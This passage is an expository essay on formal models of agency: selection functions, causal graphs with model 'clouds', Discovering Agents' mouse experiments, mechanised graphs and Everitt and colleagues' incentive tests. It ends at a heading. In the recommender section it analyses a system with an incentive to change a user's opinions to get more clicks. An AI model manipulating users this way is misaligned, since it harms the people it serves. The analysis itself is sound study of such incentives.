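*Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) calls a selection function closed if it treats two actions alike whenever both lead to the same outcome. This property separates the judge from someone who only cares about outcomes. A selection function that maximises a number attached to the outcome is closed. The judge's isn't, because when the others agree, both of his possible votes produce the same winner and he still accepts only one of them.

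### Can every such node be a utility maximiser?

When a commenter pointed Wentworth to Gal and Pfeffer's paper, he replied that the main difference was that they used explicit utility and maximisation nodes and he did not. He added that this might not matter. A node that reads a cloud can certainly be a maximiser, but he did not know whether every such node could be described as maximising some utility, however artificial.

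He thought either answer would be useful. If the converse held, he could apply Gal and Pfeffer's equivalence results. If it failed, goal-directed behaviour would differ clearly from arbitrary behaviour, and having a utility function would rule out some behaviour. The commenter thought an agent should basically always have a utility function, because on Dennett's view an agent is something to which we ascribe beliefs and goals.

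The exchange ended there, but a small example answers part of the question. (It is an illustration, not Wentworth's own.) A toddler can press a button or leave it alone, and a light is then either on or off. She presses the button whenever pressing it would make a difference to the light, and leaves it alone otherwise. Write u(press, on) for the utility of pressing the button and having the light on, and so on. To explain her choices, a utility function has to satisfy one condition for each model:

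| What she believes about the button | She chooses to | Condition on her utility |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on either way | leave it | u(leave, on) > u(press, on) |
| Pressing turns the light on | press | u(press, on) > u(leave, off) |
| The light is off either way | leave it | u(leave, off) > u(press, off) |
| Pressing turns the light off | press | u(press, off) > u(leave, on) |

Together, the four conditions require

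u(leave, on) > u(press, on) > u(leave, off) > u(press, off) > u(leave, on),

which is impossible. No fixed utility over actions and outcomes makes her choices the best ones. A utility that is the same in all cases would permit everything she does, but only because it permits everything, so it should not count as an explanation.

We can still easily understand the toddler as wanting to make a difference. But whether an action makes a difference depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is a property of the model and cannot be determined from the action and outcome alone. We can therefore ascribe beliefs and a goal to her without being able to write the goal as a utility function of her action and the outcome, so Dennett's view does not settle Wentworth's question.

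Her case is also unusual. There are 16 ways to assign one of two actions to each of four models. The number of them that a utility function can explain depends on what the utility may depend on:

| The utility may depend on | Rules it can explain, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| the state of the light, with one state strictly preferred and ties broken in any way | 8 |
| the action and the state of the light | 14 |
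| the action, the state of the light and the model | 16 |

The two exceptions in the middle row are the toddler's rule and its opposite, pressing the button only when pressing it does nothing. The bottom row includes every rule because we can give utility 1 to whatever the node does under each model and 0 to everything else. But we must already know the node's response to every model to write that utility down, so we can't use it to predict anything new. One of Gal and Pfeffer's networks could represent the toddler in the same way, as a chance node with the model as its parent and a table that lists her response to each model.

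### Uncertain models and published results

The figure of 14 out of 16 shows that a utility function is a weak constraint when all four models are certain about the light. Expected utility constrains behaviour much more once a model can contain probabilities. Consider a commuter who takes the bus if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be on time, and otherwise takes whichever of the bus and the train is more likely to be on time. On a market day, the bus is 50 per cent likely to be on time and the train is certain to be, so she takes the bus. On a strike day, the bus is 10 per cent likely to be on time and the train is certain to be late, so she takes the bus again.

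Now suppose she has to leave home without knowing which kind of day it is, and the two are equally likely. The bus is then on time with probability 0.3 and the train with probability 0.5, so she takes the train. But the expected advantage of the bus over the train is the average of its advantages on the two kinds of day, so if the bus is strictly better on each, it is also better on average. No utility that depends only on how she travels and whether she arrives on time can explain all three choices, although "good enough" is an ordinary way to decide.

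With two actions and two outcomes, we can plot each model as a point, with the probability of the good outcome under one action on the horizontal axis and under the other on the vertical axis. Leaving ties aside, an expected utility can explain a rule only if a straight line separates the models where the rule picks one action from the models where it picks the other. No straight line does this for the commuter, whose boundary has a bend, or for the toddler, who picks one action at two opposite corners of the square and the other action at the remaining two.

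Economists have a related test for choices from menus. If someone picks an item from a long menu, she should also pick it from any shorter menu that includes it. When someone picks one item from every possible menu, a strict ranking can explain her choices exactly when they pass this test. The wine diner fails it because he picks the wine at 30 when the choices are 20, 30 and 40, but picks the one at 20 if the most expensive wine has run out.

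He fails even if the list of wines never changes and his utility can depend on both the wine and its price. Suppose three wines cost 10, 20 and 30, so he orders the one at 20. If the price of the cheapest rises to 40, he orders the one at 30. He has reversed his choice between these two wines although their prices haven't changed.

Each model of the world defines a menu of every action paired with its outcome. Because a model gives only one outcome per action, some menus never arise, and the test for shorter menus can miss an inconsistency. The toddler never reverses a choice between the same two options, and she fails only because her four choices together form a circle. For certain models and a finite number of options, a strict utility function requires exactly that the choices contain no such circles.

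Hedges and colleagues give the closest published answer to Wentworth's question. They say that the goal of voting for the winner has no general utility representation if an outcome specifies only who won. A modeller can either redefine the outcomes to include the votes, which changes the outcomes for every player, or work out suitable payoffs by hand for each new game.

Their two remedies correspond to the lower two rows of the table above. The first is enough for this judge, who can be given utility 1 when his vote matches the winner and 0 when it doesn't. The toddler needs the second, because no utility over actions and outcomes works. So the answer to Wentworth's question is no if the utility has to stay the same when the model changes, and trivially yes if it can change too. For an agent like the toddler, a decision node with a fixed utility makes wrong predictions, but one that takes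 the model as an input can still be correct.

### Where the model is in the physical world

The formula (A → B) → A assumes a function from actions to outcomes, but an embedded agent does not find one in its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such agents as having to optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'". They must also use models small enough to fit inside that environment, and reason about themselves as physical systems made of parts. The investor's brain, for example, is made of neurons, and no arrow connects any of them to an equation.

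Wentworth took up this problem the day after he published the investment example. In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (johnswentworth, 2020), he asks how agents can arise from parts that are not agents. Adding arrows to an ordinary causal graph never produces a cloud, but he suggests that a detailed graph without clouds can have a simplified description that contains one.

A simplified description, in his sense, leaves out most of the detail but still lets us correctly answer some questions about the detailed graph, including questions about interventions. A cloud is justified only if there are physical changes to the detailed graph whose effects match what the simplified graph predicts when we change the model inside the cloud.

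He gives an example of a detector attached to many measurements of the same quantity. Ten thermometers hang in a bath at 38 degrees, each accurate to a tenth of a degree, and an alarm sounds if one of them differs from the rest by more than a degree. The alarm never sounds while all ten are left in the bath, but it does if someone takes one out and holds it at 20 degrees. In the detailed graph, the alarm depends on the ten readings, while in the simplified graph it depends on the model and sounds when the arrow from the bath to a thermometer is missing.

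The match is imperfect, since the alarm stays silent if the thermometer is removed but happens to be held at 38 degrees. As Wentworth points out, the alarm is also not an agent, because it is not part of the model it reads. The investor is part of her model of the world, so to be complete, that model must contain a model of herself, which contains a model of the world, and so on.

Wentworth compares this to a program that contains its own source code. The model can be finite if the investor expands each copy only when a question requires it, although it is unclear which questions she could then answer. Another commenter asked why she couldn't treat herself as a black box. Wentworth agreed that she could in theory, but said she then couldn't learn anything from, for example, a scan of her own brain.

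On this account, whether something is an agent depends partly on the level of description. A simpler model of the investor has one cloud, but a complete physical model has none. The simpler model can still be wrong, so agency isn't a matter of taste. If we put the standing order in a cloud, we wrongly predict that it will stop when the payout becomes fixed, when in fact it will continue.

### A model that is wrong

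A reader objected that Wentworth's notation uses one symbol, M, for both the actual model and the agent's beliefs about the model. Changing M therefore changes the payout and the investor's beliefs about it at the same time, whereas real people learn of such a change late or never.

In the first of two replies, Wentworth said that one could easily draw the two models separately, with an agent that reads one cloud and acts on things outside it. He found this less interesting because game theorists usually assume that ideal players know the rules and each other's strategies, which makes the two models the same.

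In a second reply, which he thought was better, he said that the cloud contains the agent's beliefs and exists only in the simplified graph, while the detailed graph is the actual model. Asking whether her beliefs are correct therefore means asking how well the simplified graph matches the detailed one. If the two don't match, the description of her as an agent fails.

Another commenter thought he had it backwards, and that agency in the everyday sense matters most where the world is too complicated to analyse. He answered that the ideal player is still the goal, and that people's limits keep them from reaching it but aren't what makes them agents.

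The second reply explains where beliefs are in the physical world, but it makes too little of mistakes. Suppose we keep separate track of the payout and of what the investor believes about it:

| Who learns that the payout is fixed at 0.50 | She invests | Actual payout | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fixed, and she knows | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It is fixed, but nobody tells her | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
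| It is still √A, but she believes a false report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standing order gains 0.25 in all three cases. In the second row, her behaviour is indistinguishable from his. In the third, she does worse than he does because she acts on a model. She still seems to be an agent there, since her false belief best explains what she does. Wentworth's first reply is the more useful one for such cases. It is also the more useful one for the mistaken baseball managers in Gal and Pfeffer's networks, which keep beliefs and reality in separate blocks from the start.

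The table also shows that, to test whether an investor uses a model of the payout, an experimenter must change the payout and make sure the investor learns of the change, either from a bank letter or through experience.

### What an agent can learn from one round

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) presents a mathematical result about agents that learn about their environment only through experience. Each agent has a memory. In each round, the agent chooses an action based on its memory, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its memory. Everything is deterministic. Two agents count as equivalent if they produce the same results in every possible environment, from every starting point.

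Wilson proves that the equivalence classes of these agents match, one to one, a kind of function that physicists use to study causal order. Their type is

(action → observation) → (memory → memory).

The input is the environment's response to each possible action, and the output is a rule for turning the old memory into the new one. Physicists require that the agent and any environment have exactly one consistent history, so the action can't depend on the observation in the same round. If two observations led to different actions, some environment would respond to each action with the observation that produces it, and both histories would be consistent.

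Wilson's type resembles Garrabrant's in that both take a function from actions to something else as input. But in Wilson's, the input is the real environment rather than a model of it, and the output is a change of memory rather than an action. The agent also learns only how the environment responds to the one action it has taken, and must guess the rest.

Suppose an investor of this kind remembers that an investment of A pays √A, so she invests 0.25 and expects 0.50. Someone has secretly fixed the payout at 0.50, so she gets what she expected. If her memory changes only when a result surprises her, she will keep investing 0.25 forever. Had the payout been fixed at 0.80, she would have noticed in the first round. Wentworth's investor stops investing at once in both cases because she reads the whole equation. To discover that the payout is fixed at 0.50, the first investor would have to invest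 a different amount now and then.

Wilson's correspondence covers every deterministic policy, including the standing order. Rewards determine a policy's score but don't affect the matching. The correspondence therefore doesn't distinguish agents that pursue something from those that don't, and it doesn't answer Wentworth's question. Garrabrant's function could be placed inside Wilson's agent as the step that turns a remembered model into an action, but the theorem doesn't require such a step.

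The result also extends to several agents, where Garrabrant had seen a difficulty. If each of two players chooses by looking at how the outcome depends on their own action, and that dependence varies with what the other player does, their choices depend on each other in a circle, which can have no consistent solution or several. The physicists' functions for several agents are the ones that always have exactly one consistent solution.

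Some of these functions have no first mover. Wilson describes a game for three players in a circle, each of whom sees one random bit. If most of the bits are 0, each player must answer with the previous player's bit. If most are 1, each must answer with the opposite of the next player's bit. Players who keep separate memories and act in a definite order can win at most three quarters of the scoring rounds on average. With a function that has no definite order, they win every time. This advantage depends on the separate memories, because players who pooled what they had seen in earlier rounds would also win every time in an ordinary order, as Wilson explains in a 2026 conference abstract. Whether any practical task offers such an advantage is an open question. A strategy without a first mover would have no causal graph in the usual sense, because the graph's arrows would form a cycle.

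## A mouse on ice: finding decisions and utilities by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents using experiments like changing the investor's payout. An agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They also describe a procedure for building a game graph from the results of such experiments, so the modeller no longer has to decide in advance which nodes are decisions and which are utilities.

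### Moving the cheese

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. D stands for the direction the mouse chooses, X for the square it reaches, and U for whether it gets the cheese, which is worth 1 to it. The arrows run D → X → U.

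A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

where the second term covers the lucky slips. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

Now someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. A mouse that knows this goes left and still succeeds with probability 0.70. A mouse that doesn't know keeps going right and succeeds with probability 0.30. Making the ice much worse has the same effect:

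| What changes | A mouse that knows goes | Its chance of cheese | A mouse that doesn't know goes | Its chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | right | 0.70 | right | 0.70 |
| the cheese is mostly on the left | left | 0.70 | right | 0.30 |
| the mouse slips three times out of four | left | 0.70 | right | 0.30 |
| both | right | 0.70 | right | 0.70 |

In the last row the two changes cancel out, so the mouse has no reason to change direction. A change can also be too small to affect its behaviour. If the mouse slips only one time in ten, going right is still best and succeeds with probability 0.82. An experimenter who tried only that change might conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

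A mouse can't be told any of this, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the squares repeatedly and letting it adapt between runs. To test a change the mouse knows about, the experimenter keeps the change in place for every run and records the mouse's behaviour once it has settled. If the mouse isn't meant to know about a change, the experimenter makes it in a single run after the behaviour has settled.

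### Before and after the policy is chosen

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls these two kinds of change pre-policy and post-policy interventions. We make a pre-policy intervention before solving the game and a post-policy intervention after solving it, when the agents keep the policies they had. This is the difference between the umbrella owner's two results, 77 and 73.5, after her forecasts became worthless. Despite the names, the distinction depends on what the agents know, not on the order of events, so a change from years ago is still post-policy for an agent who never heard of it.

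Ignorance can do more harm when there are several agents. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. Going to university lowers a hard worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and getting a job raises either's by 5. The only information the firm's hiring system gets about the worker is whether they have a degree. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

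Suppose a new law sends every worker to university. If the firm knows about the law, it knows that a degree no longer distinguishes one worker from another. Hiring everyone is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm and rejecting everyone is worth −0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

If the firm doesn't know, the result depends on which equilibrium the players were in. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone who applies but would reject anyone with a degree. This plan doesn't lower the firm's payoff as long as no graduates apply. Under the law, the firm rejects everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is −1.5. In another equilibrium, everyone was already going to university, and the worker still gets 3.5.

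In this example, the worker knows about the law, but the firm may not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to such cases, where each agent accounts only for the interventions it can see.

### Mechanism nodes

A mechanised causal graph can represent both kinds of intervention. It gives every ordinary variable V an extra parent, the mechanism node M_V, whose value is the rule by which V depends on its other parents. For the mouse, M_X is how slippery the ice is, M_U is where the cheese tends to be, and M_D is the mouse's decision rule. M_V is one entry in Wentworth's M, which was a list of all the equations in a graph.

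Moving the cheese for one run is an intervention on U, and moving it permanently is an intervention on M_U. The mouse responds only to the permanent change, so the graph has an arrow from M_U to M_D. Another arrow runs from M_X to M_D, because the best direction depends on the ice.

These arrows point the opposite way from D → X → U. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because the grass needs water. The water affects the grass, but the way grass responds to water influences his watering policy. As with Wentworth's investor, no effect travels back in time. Unlike arrows between ordinary variables, arrows between mechanisms may form a loop, as when each of two players adapts to the other's rule.

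Koller and Milch's test for s-reachability already adds one such node to a diagram. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid gave every variable its own parameter node. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that the parameters could be linked but did not consider those links. Without them, the graph would predict that the mouse goes right no matter where the cheese is.

Earlier work also treated a soft intervention on a variable as the same as setting its parameter node. Hammond and colleagues consider the two essentially equivalent if there is only one agent and it remembers enough. The equivalence holds when someone trains the mouse to follow a different rule, but not when someone moves the cheese, which has two different results in the table above even though there is only one mouse.

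### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To separate ends from means, the experimenter has to disconnect variables. Kenton and colleagues do this with structural mechanism interventions, which set M_V so that V no longer depends on its ordinary parents. For example, the experimenter could hand out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The agent has to know about these changes too.

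An arrow from M_W to M_V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. M_V can still respond to M_W when W no longer affects its children.
2. M_V no longer responds to M_W when V no longer affects its children.

The arrow from M_U to M_D meets both conditions. For condition 1, there is nothing to disconnect because U has no children. For condition 2, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. The mouse then has no reason to change direction when the cheese moves.

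The arrow from M_X to M_D fails condition 1. If the cheese comes by lottery, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is.

Condition 2 excludes cases where one mechanism changes another for no purpose. For example, hard water slowly leaves scale in a kettle, which then takes longer to boil, so the usual hardness of the water influences the mechanism for the boiling time. But the scale would build up just the same if nobody were waiting for the water to boil, so this arrow isn't terminal.

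### From experiments to labels and back

Kenton and colleagues use three algorithms, one of which finds the arrows. To test for an arrow from W to V, it holds every other variable fixed, including the mechanism nodes, and tries different values of W. If V changes under at least one combination of the other values, it draws the arrow. It then checks both conditions for each arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal arrows.

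The labelling algorithm turns the result into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and a chance node otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The algorithm then deletes the mechanism nodes. In the mouse's graph, it correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node.

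The remaining algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised one. It gives every variable a mechanism node and draws an arrow from M_V to M_D whenever V is s-reachable from the decision D. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the same agent's utilities and D can affect it without going through another of them. (The printed steps leave out the requirement that V be a utility, which would make the arrow from the ice terminal. The lemma that goes with them includes it.)

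Finding the arrows takes many experiments. Even if every mechanism were limited to deterministic rules, the procedure as written would need 640 settings for the mouse, and adding a fourth yes-or-no variable at the end of the chain would raise this to 6,656. In a reply under *Discovering Agents*, a forum post that summarises the paper of the same name, zac_kenton (2022) estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the number of combinations to try for each pair grows exponentially, although the paper mentions that faster methods exist.

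Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, responded to the same concern by saying that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He thinks the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which gives a disagreement about labels a definite meaning. This defence is reasonable, because two people who disagree about whether X is a utility can at least agree on what the mouse would have to do under a cheese lottery to prove one of them wrong.

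### Five assumptions

The labelling algorithm can find a decision under fairly weak conditions. The model must include something the agent cares about, or a step on the way to it. The experimenter must be able to change this enough to alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond. Under these conditions alone, however, the algorithm may also label things as decisions that are not. To guarantee a correct game graph, Kenton and colleagues assume that:

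1. each agent's decisions and the utilities they affect form one connected group, separate from every other agent's;
2. agents respond to every change in a mechanism by maximising expected utility, in every situation they could face;
3. an agent that has several equally good rules always chooses among them by the same fixed order;
4. only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges;
5. the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

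Assumption 1 rules out two agents with a shared utility, as well as some agents that reach their goals only through other people. Suppose a host cares only about whether a guest comes to dinner, and the guest cares about the food. The guest can't see the menu in advance but knows how the host usually cooks. The host's cooking affects the guest's decision rule, but once that rule is held fixed, nothing the host cooks changes whether the guest comes. The procedure therefore labels the cooking a chance node, even though the host may be cooking to attract the guest.

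Kenton and colleagues regard the other assumptions as more benign. The assumption of optimal play seems less benign than they suggest, because few animals or people would play optimally under every change an experimenter could think of.

The assumption about ties also excludes some ordinary behaviour. Someone who wants a light on presses the switch if it works. If the switch is dead, she presses it only when the light is off. Pressing a dead switch makes no difference, so her rule is always optimal. But she still responds to the light after the experimenter disconnects the switch, so the arrow fails condition 2 and pressing doesn't count as a decision.

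Assumption 4 is close to a definition. It requires that anything that adapts for the sake of its consequences be a decision in the true game graph. A modeller who thinks a plant growing towards the light makes no decisions would have to give up either that view or the assumption.

### What the theorems prove

If a modeller erases the labels from a game that satisfies all five assumptions, the algorithms that find and label the arrows recover the correct game graph, including which nodes belong to which agent (Theorem 1).

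The mouse example shows how the proof works. The experimenter removes the ice, so that the mouse always ends up where it meant to go. The mouse then goes right if the cheese is always on the right and left if it is always on the left, which reveals the arrow from M_U to M_D. If the experimenter then carries the mouse to a fixed square, all its decision rules are equally good. Because the mouse breaks ties in a fixed order, its rule stays the same wherever the cheese is, so the arrow is terminal. The same construction works for any decision and any utility that the decision can affect without going through another utility of the same agent.

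The theorem shows that anyone who accepts its assumptions can recover the labels from experiments, but not that some things in nature really are decisions. The result is still substantial for the two decision theorists' argument about influence diagrams, because the critic wanted to recognise an agent by its structure, and the mechanised graph supplies a structure to look for.

According to Theorem 2, converting a game graph that satisfies the assumptions into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. According to Theorem 3, the same holds for the opposite round trip under two further conditions. The mechanised graph must be one that some game satisfying the assumptions could produce, and every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism must also have an incoming terminal edge.

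The kettle example shows why the last condition is necessary. Its graph has an arrow from the mechanism for hardness to the mechanism for boiling time, but no terminal edge. The labelling algorithm therefore labels both variables as chance nodes and deletes the mechanisms. Converting back adds arrows only into the mechanisms of decisions, so the arrow between the two mechanisms is lost.

There are more mechanised graphs than game graphs. With the mouse's three variables, six arrows between mechanisms are possible. Each can be absent, ordinary or terminal, which gives 3⁶ = 729 patterns, though many of these could never come from an experiment. There are only 27 ways to label three nodes as decisions, utilities or chance nodes. A game graph can therefore leave out causal facts that a mechanised graph includes.

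The theorems cover only the graphs. Neither kind of graph contains the probabilities 0.75 and 0.9, so neither determines which way the mouse goes.

### A rock and a toddler

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe minimises the flow of water. An influence diagram with the rock's size as the decision and low flow as the utility would predict that size correctly, but the rock would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. The mechanised graph has no arrow from the flow's mechanism to the rock's, so the rock's size is not a decision.

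Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), which depends on whether naming an objective gives a shorter description of a system's behaviour. They argue that this kind of test can wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it considers only what the system actually does. It also works poorly for the mouse, because the single word "right" already describes all of the mouse's behaviour, and naming an objective can't make that description shorter.

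The same experiment distinguishes the careful umbrella owner from the grandmother's pupil, because only the careful owner's graph has an arrow from the forecast's mechanism to the rule for the umbrella.

The toddler who presses a button only when pressing makes a difference to a light is a harder case, because no fixed utility over her action and the light can explain her choices. Suppose the graph contains only her action D and the light L. The definition then applies as follows:

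1. If the light is off either way, she leaves the button alone. If pressing turns it on, she presses. Her rule therefore responds to the light's mechanism, and there is an arrow from M_L to M_D.
2. The light has no children, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the arrow meets condition 1.
3. Disconnecting her action means making the light ignore the button. The light is then either on or off whatever she does, and she leaves the button alone in both cases. Her rule no longer responds to M_L, so the arrow meets condition 2.

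The arrow appears to be terminal, which makes pressing a decision and the light a utility. But the resulting game graph leads to wrong predictions. Someone who prefers the light on would press only when pressing turns it on, and someone who prefers it off would press only when pressing turns it off. The toddler presses in both cases. Theorem 1 remains true because it applies only to agents that maximise expected utility, which she doesn't do.

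The same steps show under which of the 16 possible rules pressing counts as a decision:

| Rule | How many | Does pressing count as a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| prefers one state of the light, and does the same thing whenever the button is dead | 4 | yes |
| prefers one state of the light, but treats a dead button differently when the light is on and when it is off | 4 | no |
| the toddler's rule and its opposite | 2 | yes |
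| always presses or never presses | 2 | no |
| ignores what a working button does, but treats a dead button differently when the light is on and when it is off | 4 | no |

The definition includes both rules that no utility over the action and the light can explain. It excludes four rules that do maximise a preference for the light, only because of how they break ties. It is therefore closer to Wentworth's condition, that the action must change when the model does, than to the requirement that a decision node maximise something.

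The round trip in Theorem 3 even leaves the toddler's graph unchanged, since someone who simply likes the light on has the same graph. The two agents differ in how M_D depends on M_L, which an arrow can't show. Hammond and colleagues add this information with a rationality relation, which gives the acceptable decision rules for every setting of the other mechanisms. These are usually the best responses, but they could also be rules that are good enough, or even the worst ones. The toddler's relation is to press the button if the light depends on it and otherwise leave it alone. This relation is a function from a model to an action, like Garrabrant's, except that it can return several acceptable rules.

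### Mechanisms that depend on each other

Much of causal machine learning relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The usual example is temperature and altitude. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the air gets colder with height in the same way in all of them, so a program that has learned this relation in Switzerland can use it in the Netherlands.

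Agents break both parts of the principle. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule. A biologist who knows how icy the floor is but can't see the cheese can infer that it is usually on the right if the mouse has settled on going right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for every decision rule and for every mechanism that is strategically relevant to one. Assumption 4 keeps a weaker version, which allows terminal edges only into the mechanisms of decisions.

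They also conclude that methods based on the principle apply only to systems without agents. This is true of a graph that leaves out how the agents learn, but may not be true of a more detailed one. In an appendix, they draw two rounds separately for a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. If we draw the mouse's game the same way, the position of the cheese in round one affects whether the mouse finds it, and this experience affects the mouse's rule in round two. If we then remove the round-one variables and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, the path through the mouse's experience becomes a direct arrow from M_U to M_D. How the mouse learns from experience need not change when the cheese moves, so the mechanisms in the two-round graph could still be independent.

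Everitt also uses repeated rounds to answer an objection from Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*. In a comment on zac_kenton's post, Carey argued that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system comes with no such division. To make one, someone would have to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. Everitt agreed that the method depends on the division, but replied that a repeated game provides a natural one, because the variables that change from round to round are ordinary and those that stay the same are mechanisms.

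This works for the mouse, which adapts only between rounds. A critique in the comments on *Discovering Agents* points out that people can change their policy in response to a single event. A shopper who sees a sign about a price rise may change her rule for the rest of the day. An arrow would then run from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, and the algorithm that finds the arrows stops with an error if it encounters such an arrow. The modeller can avoid this by making the sign a parent of the shopper's decision, so that one larger rule covers what she does with or without the sign. But the modeller has to think of the sign in advance.

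## A content recommender and a robot that can alter its reward: reading incentives off a diagram

Once a modeller has labelled the decisions and utilities in a graph, the graph alone can rule out some kinds of behaviour. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give tests that use only the arrows and labels. These tests suit machine-learning systems, because the arrows often follow from what the designers let a system observe and what they reward it for, even when the probabilities and utility values are unknown.

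One of their examples is a recommender that chooses which posts to show a user. It has a model of her opinions, and its utility is the number of clicks. The main arrows run

original opinions → model of opinions → posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

and there are two more, from original opinions to influenced opinions and from posts to clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the recommender to change her opinions so that she clicks more.

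### What an agent would gain from knowing something

A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. To test for this, we add an information link from the variable to the decision. We then look for an open path, following arrows in either direction, between the variable and any utility that the decision can affect. Whether a path is open at a node W in the middle depends on what the agent knows, including its own decision:

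- If the path runs through W (A → W → B) or branches out from it (A ← W → B), knowing W blocks the path.
- If two arrows meet at W (A → W ← B), W blocks the path unless the agent knows W or something downstream of it.

A code key illustrates the rule for arrows that meet. An intercepted message depends on both the key and the enemy's plan. A spy who has only the key learns nothing about the plan, but a spy who also has the message can decode it and learn the plan.

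The recommender already observes its model of the user, but her original opinions still have potential value of information. A path runs from them through her influenced opinions to her clicks, and nothing the recommender observes blocks it. Knowing her original opinions could help if the model is inaccurate.

### Responding to something unseen

A policy responds to a variable if intervening on it would sometimes change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. To test for this, we delete each information link that fails the test for value of information, then look for a path that follows the arrows from the variable to the decision.

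An agent may have an incentive to respond to a variable it does not observe. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades using only their gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, race influences which school a student attends and the school influences the student's grades, but gender has no effect on grades, so only the link from the school passes the test. The path from race through the school to the prediction remains, so the predictor may have an incentive to respond to race.

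Race has no value of information here, because the predictor already has the school as an input and race affects grades only through the school. If the university withholds the school, no path leads from race to the prediction any more, but adding race as an input could now improve the prediction.

### Changing something as a means

An instrumental control incentive concerns variables that the agent can affect. Write X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and in some situation the agent can observe,

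E[U, with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. On the left, the decision d affects only X, and everything else happens as the optimal policy would have it.

A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a numerical example. The recommender picks five posts in advance, and each ends with a link to the next. The user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and a link to a panda post with probability 0.4. But once she has clicked on a panda post, she likes pandas so much that she clicks every later panda link.

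Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the recommender shows pandas. If the user saw the panda posts but had the opinions she would have had after cat posts, she would click on each link with probability 0.4, which gives 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.66. Since 0.66 differs from 2, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

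An instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path follows the arrows from the decision through X to a utility. Such a path runs through the user's influenced opinions but not through her original opinions, even though the recommender would benefit if it could choose her original opinions.

### What the tests guarantee

Everitt and colleagues prove that all three tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a test finds no suitable path, no choice of probabilities and utilities for that graph can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if the test does find one, at least one choice produces the incentive, though others may not. The same is true of Koller and Milch's test for s-reachability. Because the three tests are complete, no test that uses the graph alone can correctly rule out more incentives.

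For value of information, completeness is harder to prove than soundness. An open path means that learning X can change the probabilities of different utilities, but the agent's maximum expected utility might stay the same, so proving completeness requires constructing a case where it rises. In the simplest case, X is the result of a fair coin flip, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't.

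These results cover diagrams with a single decision. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the test for value of information to diagrams with several decisions. Deleting one useless link can make another useless, so they repeat the test until every remaining link passes. An observation can be valuable exactly when its link remains after this process.

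Their theorem requires a soluble diagram, one whose decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each without knowing its rules for the earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always meets this condition, but some forgetful agents do too. The theorem also leaves out the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Suppose a driver parks in one of two car parks in the morning and has to walk to the right one in the evening. The link from her morning decision to her evening one passes the test, but she loses nothing by forgetting where she parked, because she can always use the same car park.

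### Rewarding predicted clicks

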